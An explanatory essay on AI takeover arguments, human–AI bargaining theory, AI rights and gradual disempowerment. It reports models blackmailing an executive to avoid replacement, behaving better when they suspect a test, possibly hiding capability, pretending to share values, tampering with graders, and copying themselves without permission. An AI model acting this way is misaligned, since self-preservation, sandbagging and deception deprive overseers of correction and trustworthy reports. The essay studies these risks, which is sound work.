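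The founders of Mechanize make a broader complaint, that these predictions of doom are unfalsifiable. Their response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing their critics have to a standard argument. Drago had made the same complaint about the Mechanize founders' own determinism. The complaint has some force here, because if well-behaved models don't count as evidence when they are too weak to rebel, then nothing anyone observes before a takeover could reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, apart from a much better theory of how AI works. They could still be right, but their near-certainty rests on the argument alone.

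### Goals without relentless pursuit

*If Anyone Builds It* assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its goals tenaciously. Grace (2022) questions this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The idea that almost any goal leads to a struggle for control fits a "utility maximizer", an agent that scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent would always have a use for more resources. But no physical system is a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable, and a system can pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it.

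Grace imagines a range of systems for keeping a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is a thermostat, a cleverer one might also open and close the windows, and the most extreme buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire to control the room's temperature. Grace expects customers to prefer something less extreme that does much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company by surprising means. If extreme maximizers are as destructive as the pessimists believe, they will first cause smaller disasters for their owners, which gives companies a commercial reason to build something milder.

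According to a standard argument, mild systems will not stay mild. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so it has a reason to make itself more consistent, and a perfectly consistent agent is a maximizer. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it reliably makes agents consistent. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences still run in a circle, from apples to bananas to pears and back to apples.

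Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a useful system will also be tenacious. A system that can run a large project for a year has to get around obstacles its designers never foresaw, and a person trying to stop it is one more obstacle. Bales and colleagues report a similar argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that systems with goals are better at complex tasks, so developers will build them deliberately or produce them by accident. Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining AI was rejected by Vinge, thinks people can get the benefits of advanced AI from systems without goals of this kind.

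Companies have mostly taken the other path and now sell agents that work alone for long periods. A weaker form of Grace's objection still applies. A good human project manager works around a late supplier without considering poisoning the board, and without having to calculate that poisoning would fail. The same training that teaches an AI to persist could teach it which obstacles to leave alone. It is uncertain whether the AI would keep to those limits in situations unlike its training, which is the same problem as with the agent and its shields.

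Grace also points out that only long-term goals give an AI much reason to conquer anything. A player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend that time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. People seldom plan a century ahead, so there may be little demand for AI that does. However, an AI that cared about the next five years could still find control useful, which would make it dangerous. And a goal such as "keep this company profitable" has no end date unless someone adds one.

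### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If its goal ranks the 100 outcomes in random order, each is equally likely to come first, so

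P(shutting down is best) = 1/100

For 99% of possible goals, the best plan begins with staying switched on. More generally, the theorem shows that in many environments, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading results of this kind fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One reason is that the example counts possible goals as if a developer picked one at random, but a company that trains its AI to shut down on request is deliberately looking for one of the rare goals on which shutting down is best. The result also describes perfect planners, which no one can build. And "power" here means having many options, which an AI can keep by declining to switch itself off, without taking anything from anyone.

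Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dealt with part of this in 2022. They showed that the result also holds for imperfect planners, provided, roughly, that changing their goals could redirect them towards many different outcomes. They were still counting possible goals, though, and Bales and colleagues note that some sceptics take the same approach. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that only some of the proposed subgoals are convergent, also imagined an AI with randomly chosen desires. The theorems therefore give a reason to worry about an AI whose goals are unknown, but they provide little evidence about one whose developers have shaped its goals with some success, and the dispute is over how much success to expect.

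### Learning values well enough

Developers might not need to give AI exactly the right values. People care about different things, and most of us do not regard it as a catastrophe that other people's values will shape part of the future. Grace therefore thinks a range of values would be acceptable, and asks whether training can produce values within that range. Yudkowsky claims that value is "fragile", meaning that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible. Yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, because they have learned what faces look like from a huge number of examples, and they draw faces better than most people can.

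Other critics see more reason for hope in how AI companies work. Collier notes that the most capable models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and that their misbehaviour has so far been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using them. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, expects existing alignment methods to mostly keep working after future advances, as they did after past ones.

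The usual reply is that learning what people value is different from valuing it. A con artist, for example, understands his victims' hopes very well. Any superintelligence would know what people want, and one that didn't care could use that knowledge to pretend to care. Grace recognizes this exception, in which training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

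The comparison with faces also fails here. Anyone can check a picture of a face by looking at it, but developers judge an AI's values mostly by what it does and says. A model that only pretended to have good values would act like a sincere one until it saw a chance to take power. Grace's argument is good evidence that training doesn't have to produce perfect values, but the optimistic case still depends on whether training tends to produce models that pretend.

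### Experiments on current models

In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power, but described some tentative signs that badly chosen rewards might cause more trouble as models improve. In one set of experiments, larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, more often wrote that they wanted to gain power and avoid shutdown, though writing about wanting power is not an attempt to gain it. In another, more capable agents with a badly specified goal strayed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly.

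In a later experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several companies work as email assistants in fictional firms. In one scenario, the researchers gave the model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then read messages revealing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

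| Model | Share of runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough on its own to produce blackmail. When the researchers removed both, the models did not blackmail anyone. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

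This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, because nobody had told the models to protect themselves. But the researchers had removed most of the less harmful options and made the compromising email hard to miss. Language models are also trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and these models may have been continuing such a story. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use. The study shows that models will sometimes do serious harm to keep their position or their goal. Blackmailing one executive to avoid replacement is still far short of wanting to rule, and the study doesn't estimate how often models would do this in an ordinary office.

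Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results on any test of this kind are weaker evidence that it will behave well outside one.

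## Whether humans and AI would fight or bargain

An AI whose goals conflicted with ours might still not fight us. Neighbouring countries often want the same land or water, but most of their disputes never become wars, because war harms even the winner. Humans and AI might avoid fighting for the same reason.

Political scientists used to explain war mainly as the pursuit of victory. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that the field now understands it as a failure of bargaining. The best-known version of this theory is in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon pointed out that an explanation of war must show both why a leader might expect to gain by fighting and why the two sides don't avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome they expect.

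### A split that beats war

Suppose humans and an AI dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's computers and power stations. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and the war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. On average, war is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humans. Humans do better than war with any share above 0.2, which leaves up to 0.8 for the AI. Any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both sides than war.

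More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning, and let a and h be the costs of war to the AI and to humans. The AI's share x then has to satisfy

p − a < x < p + h

Whenever humans and AI would both lose something by fighting, there is a way to divide resources that both would prefer to a fight. This is true even if they have different goals and dislike each other.

They don't need to be equally strong either, but the stronger side would get better terms. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.95, it would insist on a share of at least 0.85, and humans would do better to hand over everything than to fight. So the theory gives a reason to expect peace, but the terms may be very bad for humans. Humanity would be defeated even without a war if it permanently gave up control because an AI threatened it.

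### Secrets and broken promises

Wars do happen, so something must prevent some of these deals. Fearon thinks there are really only two ways for rational opponents to fail to reach one.

The first is hidden information. Suppose that in the example above, humans wrongly believe the AI's chance of winning is only 0.4. They think war is worth 0.5 to them, so they will let the AI have at most 0.5. The AI knows its real chances and will not take less than 0.6. It could tell humans they are mistaken, but they might not believe it, because a weak AI would also have a reason to claim to be strong.

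The second is that one side may be unable to trust the other's promises, even if both know all the facts. This matters most when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose there are two periods with a prize of 1 in each, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. Humans would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8. By the second period, the AI will have improved so much that humans would win with probability 0.1. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

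| | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Peace on the best terms humans can expect | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

Even if the AI lets humans have the whole prize now, it can insist on 0.8 in the second period, because war would then be worth that much to it, so humans attack. Both sides would prefer certain deals to this war. For example, if the AI took nothing now and only 0.4 later, humans would get 1.6 and the AI 0.4. The AI would willingly promise this, but humans will still attack unless it can commit itself to keeping the promise once it is strong.

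If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to them, and they would have no reason to attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars in which striking first is a big advantage. This is an argument for slower AI progress even if no one learns to control AI's goals.

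With AI, though, a human "attack" may just be an engineer switching off a server. While an AI is weak, people lose almost nothing by doing this, and nobody would call it a war. The danger comes if people wait until an attack would bring heavy losses, while still expecting to be weaker later. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to seem less capable than it was until the shift in power was complete.

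Keeping the peace can also take up resources. In the first example, suppose each side had to spend 0.15 of the prize on guarding against the other, and the winner of a war could stop spending. Only 0.7 would be left to divide, but the AI needs at least 0.6 and humans at least 0.2, a total of 0.8. Powell argues that states may fight to eliminate a threat that would take too many resources to deter forever. Humans might face the same problem if they had to monitor every powerful AI permanently.

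### Why AI might be hard to bargain with

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He assumes that AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He thinks they would have to act together to some extent but wouldn't need a government. They could vote online and pool money in cryptocurrencies, or fight a civil war as scattered guerrillas. He concludes that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe.

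Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war with AI, and weapons that kill people may have no effect on software. Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty does not by itself make the two sides disagree, because both might find the result equally hard to predict. But he expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence differently, and many humans to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI can never be more than a docile tool will see no reason to negotiate with it.

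Goldstein recommends measuring AI's capabilities better and doing more research on how AI systems work. This would help if ignorance were the cause of conflict, but knowing an opponent better does not always make peace more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it became more certain of what he wanted. If researchers discovered that an AI wanted something humans could never accept, people would be right to try to stop it rather than bargain with it.

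Power could shift quickly because AI improves as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI may begin to improve itself. The most important things to bargain over would also shift power. An AI that humans allowed to improve itself even a little would be stronger in the next negotiation, while one that accepted an off switch would be weaker. Goldstein compares these concessions to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

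Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without negotiating if they settle on a conspicuous line, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. These limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside our cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

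Some of his proposals conflict. He wants AIs to have varied designs so that they find it hard to act together, but he also proposes giving them their own country, where they could organise.

Goldstein makes a good case that the usual causes of peace would be weaker between humans and AI than they are between human states, but he does not show that war would follow. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that even Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory therefore supports at most a tendency toward war.

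### Giving AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs legal rights to make conflict with humans less likely. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI will have a reason to resist. The company benefits from the replacement, but the AI's retaliation might harm everyone.

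They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between rivals to build superhuman AI. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Threatening to punish AIs would not change their incentive to attack, because they already expect to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably change it either. Such a right would let humans exploit AIs while treating them just well enough to make revolt a bad choice. When an attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they could give up 1,500 for this and still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if an attack were worth only 3,999, giving AIs the necessary 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that required them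 to give up so much.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts could enforce small deals like this one, but not a promise to refrain from overthrowing humanity, because after a breach there might be no court left. In the model, each small exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. AIs would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter them.

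The proposal leaves out rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because these could make AIs harder to monitor or suddenly more powerful. It takes no firm position on political rights, whereas Goldstein's war paper suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. And none of these groups faced a partner that could copy itself or might soon be far more capable than they were.

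The model's result is also sensitive to discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and think that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of exchanges is enough. For example, if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because there is a small chance that the relationship will end, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Gains that grew quickly could reverse this result.

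Peace also requires that neither side knows which exchange will be the last, because an AI that knew when it would stop needing humans could plan to attack then. Rights make peace stable in the model, but mutual attack is stable too, since neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

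### Trade without a living wage

Peace will remain worthwhile only if humans continue to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people can profitably sell their work even to someone who does it better. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would lose her $500 in fees, so she does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for something more valuable.

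The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but people's wages may still be too low to live on, because an employer will not pay more than it would cost to get the work done another way. If a machine can do a person's daily work for $2, the person can earn at most $2 a day, even if food and shelter cost $10. AIs that wanted land and energy for themselves could push the cost of living up further.

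Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, largely because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own property, and those with enough of it would not need wages. But as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, trade in property keeps the peace only until the AIs have bought what they want, and after that peace depends on human work being valuable.

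Salib and Goldstein accept that whether AIs would fight or bargain depends on what the AIs are short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI that lacked chips could pay them generously in other things. An AI that lacked energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve an energy shortage, perhaps with nuclear fusion. It might, but an AI with unlimited ambitions could find a use for the extra energy too.

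### When taking is easier than trading

A much stronger party may prefer to take what it wants rather than bargain. Goldstein says his model does not apply to humans who step on anthills, because they risk almost nothing by doing so. Salib and Goldstein write that if an AI could reliably overpower humanity and had no use for trade, humans would die whether or not they granted it rights.

Grace argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that a big difference in intelligence need not prevent trade between AIs and humans. People who expect AI to ignore human offers often remark that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach or driving away other insects, and we could easily give them food in return. We don't trade with them mainly because we can't explain the jobs or agree on terms, but AIs and humans can talk to each other.

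Grace is right about the ants, but being able to talk and offer something valuable is not enough for safety. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. The islanders had traded with the Dutch for years and signed agreements with them. The company killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all the islanders and brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees. It could do this profitably because it was much stronger and could replace the islanders' labour. An AI with enough robots might have the same advantages over us.

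Salib and Goldstein reply that few AIs would be strong enough to ignore the losses a war would bring. The AI would have to win quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy the things it wanted. Humans could also increase its losses with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a system that wrecked the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In the first example, if the AI's chance of winning were 0.95, raising its losses in a war from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the smallest share it would accept from 0.85 to 0.55. These measures are a form of deterrence, and they could be triggered by accident, as nuclear deterrents could.

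### Peace as a delay

Deals might only postpone the conflict. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which an AI of moderate power gets rights, so it trades instead of attacking. It could then use its wealth to become so powerful that it has nothing more to gain from peace, and attack humans who might have won the earlier war but now have no chance.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to let regulators monitor how they used computing power, and the law would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. But Goldstein finds in his war paper that limits on self-improvement are very hard to bargain over, and humans would have to enforce them against AIs that were growing richer.

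The proposal to give AIs rights also has a problem with trust, because it depends on making human promises believable. Some people fear that humans could never take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein answer that after a serious scare, people would probably unite and override those rights. An AI can foresee this too, so it would have less reason to rely on them.

Trade could still delay a conflict. If it added 0.2 to the prize in each period of the earlier example, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to humans, and they would no longer have a reason to attack. But trade would not make humans stronger in the second period, so they would have to use the time well, for example by learning how to build AIs with better goals. Salib and Goldstein accept that forbidding dangerous AIs might be wiser if it were feasible, and offer their plan in case such AIs emerge anyway.

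Even if everyone keeps their contracts, people can still agree to bad terms. AIs that consistently made better deals than people could come to own most of the economy without attacking anyone or breaking a contract.

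## How humans could lose control without a conflict

People could also lose control of their future without any AI wanting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. Advanced AI would remove that dependence.

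In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. As in Critch and Russell's production web, firms that insist on human decisions will lose business to firms that don't. People will also stop preparing for jobs they expect to disappear. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to spend years learning it, so even before AI can fully replace human accountants, there may be few left to go back to.

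Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, which machine soldiers might have obeyed, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within days.

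Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need healthy human believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

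Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one of these systems to weaken people's defences in the others. If wages disappeared, for example, voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. That would keep people fed, but they would depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

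All this assumes that AI eventually does nearly every important job better than people. If a few essential jobs still needed humans, the people who did them would have a lot of bargaining power. Dockworkers, for example, can close a country's ports even though they are a tiny part of its workforce. But they use that power mainly to benefit dockworkers, and people in the remaining essential jobs might likewise not protect everyone else.

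### From 1% to half

A small difference in growth rates can shift control surprisingly quickly. Suppose AI runs 1% of the world's assets for its own ends, and these grow by 30% a year. Humans run the rest, which grows by 3% a year. The two are equal after t years, where

0.01 × 1.30ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ

so t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03), or about 20 years. If all assets are worth 100 at the start, they develop like this:

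| Year | AI-run assets | Human-run assets | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |

People might not notice much for the first ten years, and by year 20 they would be 80% richer than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people prosper while their share of economic power shrinks. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would delay parity by only about ten years.

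The example assumes that assets can leave human ownership. If AI systems owned nothing at the start, their share would stay at zero. An AI-run fund that grows by 30% a year for a human owner still counts as human wealth, however little the owner understands about it. People could also withdraw money from AI-run assets through taxes or dividends. If they took out 21% every year, those assets would grow by less than 3% a year, and the AI share would never rise above 1%.

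Humans could lose control of assets in several ways. The law might let AIs own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a less direct route, the "A-corp", which is a company that AI runs and people own. An AI in charge of one might have goals of its own. The owners would not naturally want it to spend their money on those goals, but they would have to notice that it was doing so. Shareholders already find it hard to tell whether a chief executive's new headquarters is good for the company, and an AI's spending could be much harder to judge. Still, 1% of the world's wealth is several trillion dollars, and AIs would have trouble diverting that much by stealth alone.

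### Keeping ownership and the vote

People may not need to be economically useful if they keep their property and their votes. Most people over 65 in rich countries do not work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it began earning huge sums from oil and gas in the 1970s, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. This suggests that good institutions can survive when the state needs less tax revenue.

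Kulveit and colleagues reply that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy is changing quickly. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could lose their livelihoods. Ownership would also do little for people who own nothing, and the poorer half of humanity has only about 2% of the world's wealth.

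Voting is the better protection for them, but it has only been tested in states run by people. A Norwegian government that ignored an election would need many police officers, judges and tax collectors to go along with it. Workers also have reason to protect pensioners, since many have retired parents and most expect to retire themselves. Votes will probably continue to count for some time in established democracies, but it is much less certain that they would still count after several decades in which the state could run without its citizens.

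### What competition selects for

Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI has bad goals, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to produce AIs that do. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster. AI systems meet all three, because customers want different things, developers build new models from old ones, and companies copy whatever works. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

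Suppose one company tells its AI manager never to break the law, and another tells its AI manager not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally make more money, and other firms will copy the instruction. Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour AIs that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. He calls such AIs "selfish", but he uses the word very broadly. It often covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed, whatever the AI intends. Selfish AI could therefore spread widely without being hostile to anyone. Hendrycks accepts that enough international coordination could stop the process by limiting competition.

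Critics answer that AI development is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Wild animals compete for food and territory, so evolution favours those that grab resources. AI models instead spread by pleasing users, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that this makes them submissive, even sycophantic. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks warnings exaggerate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that deliberate breeding can go wrong too, because developers judge a complex AI by its behaviour and can easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They add that AI models have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws, though they accept that evolution did not cause this.

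The comparison with dogs is more reassuring about how an AI would treat its owners than about how it would treat everyone else. People bred guard dogs to be loyal to one household and dangerous to strangers. Similarly, a company might prefer an AI that serves it faithfully and misleads its regulators.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when selection would favour AI that helps people. Copies of an AI share software and data centres, so one failure can hit all of them at once. Helping people slows the growth of a family of AIs in normal times, but it saves the family after a failure if people restore mainly the copies that have helped them.

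A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal period, each selfish copy is replaced by three copies, while each helpful copy spends some of its resources on people and leaves only two. In one period out of ten, a failure destroys every copy and people restore only the helpful ones. If a fraction f of the copies are helpful, the family's long-run growth depends on

0.9 × log(3 − f) + 0.1 × log(f)

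A family of copies grows fastest in the long run when f, the share of helpful copies, is 0.3. A family with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, and one with only helpful copies grows more slowly than a mixture. If a quarter of the selfish copies can recover from a failure without human help, the best value of f falls to zero and selection no longer favours helping people.

In the full model, helpful AI can disappear in three ways. AIs may learn to restore themselves, they may become so numerous that each receives too little human help, or people may stop checking which AIs deserve help. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may not be enough to stop the human population from shrinking. However, as long as AIs cannot restore themselves, they cannot drive humans to extinction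 in the model, because a shrinking human population weakens them as well.

Punishing selfish AI is also hard to get right. When people judge AIs imperfectly, weak penalties don't change the AIs' behaviour, and very strong ones can favour AIs that are good at hiding their selfishness. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

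### Warnings from loyal AI

If developers make AI loyal to its users, it could warn them that they are giving away too much control. This would help anyone who had not noticed the problem, but many people will notice and be unable to do anything about it alone. Imagine a company director whose AI truthfully tells her that humans will lose control of the economy if every firm automates its management. If her rivals automate and she does not, she will ruin her company without preventing that loss. For this reason, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human control as the default outcome even if developers make AI do what its users want.

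Loyal AI could also help the rivals reach an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the pace of an automated economy. Loyal AI would counter gradual disempowerment if it helped people act together, but would speed up the process if it only helped each user get ahead of the others.

People can also lose control to an AI that only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines an AI that can only talk to its user, and concludes that the AI becomes an actor at the rate the user stops second-guessing it. A driver may check every direction from a new navigation system in the first week and none by the tenth, by which point the system is effectively choosing the route. A safety test before launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding can become outdated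 because the AI's answers affect how closely people check later ones.

### Time to correct mistakes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains why even slow change might not give people time to put things right. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. In her illustrative scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war instead of cooperating on a recovery.

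This path ends in collapse, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave an efficient and peaceful civilization that no longer needs people. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

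In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both accounts for leaving out resistance. In their scenarios, each harm makes the next one worse and meets little resistance. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on AI. He adds that the United States, China and the European Union already regulate AI differently, so a uniform worldwide loss of control is unlikely.

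He is right that people will resist, but it is less clear that they will win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and hanged some of them, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters did better, largely because studios could not yet make films without them. People will therefore have the most power to resist while AI still depends on them, which is also when they have the least reason to be alarmed. Jedlička also thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict, for example between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it.

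States have also brought very powerful companies under control before. The British East India Company once had an army of more than 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Parliament gradually restricted it and in 1858 took over its territory. But Parliament had its own taxes and soldiers, while a future government might depend on the companies it was trying to control. A government that kept control of its companies might still escape its citizens' control if it automated its ministries and army to keep up with rival governments.

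### Telling delegation from loss

A government that lets an independent central bank set interest rates still has control, because it could realistically take the decision back. It might lose that ability without any change in the law, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, formal authority can survive after real influence has gone.

A practical way to test whether people can take decisions back from AI is to try it. Hospitals practise working without their computer systems, and a bank or ministry could likewise run for a week without AI. It could record what failed, what the exercise cost and how many employees could still do the work. A sharp rise in the cost every year would be a warning that reliance on AI was becoming permanent. Even today, a majority of voters usually cannot get a particular data centre shut down, so the relevant sign is a decline in people's influence from today's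 level.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure:

- the share of the economy that AI produces, counted separately from both labour and capital;
- the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes;
- how much money AI spends without supervision;
- how complicated laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them;
- how much of the most popular writing, music and video people still make.

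None of these indicators would prove that a loss of control was permanent. Labour's share of income, for example, could fall simply because more people were living comfortably on their investments. The indicators would be most useful alongside practical tests of whether people could take over again. The armed forces especially need such tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking these changes over time.

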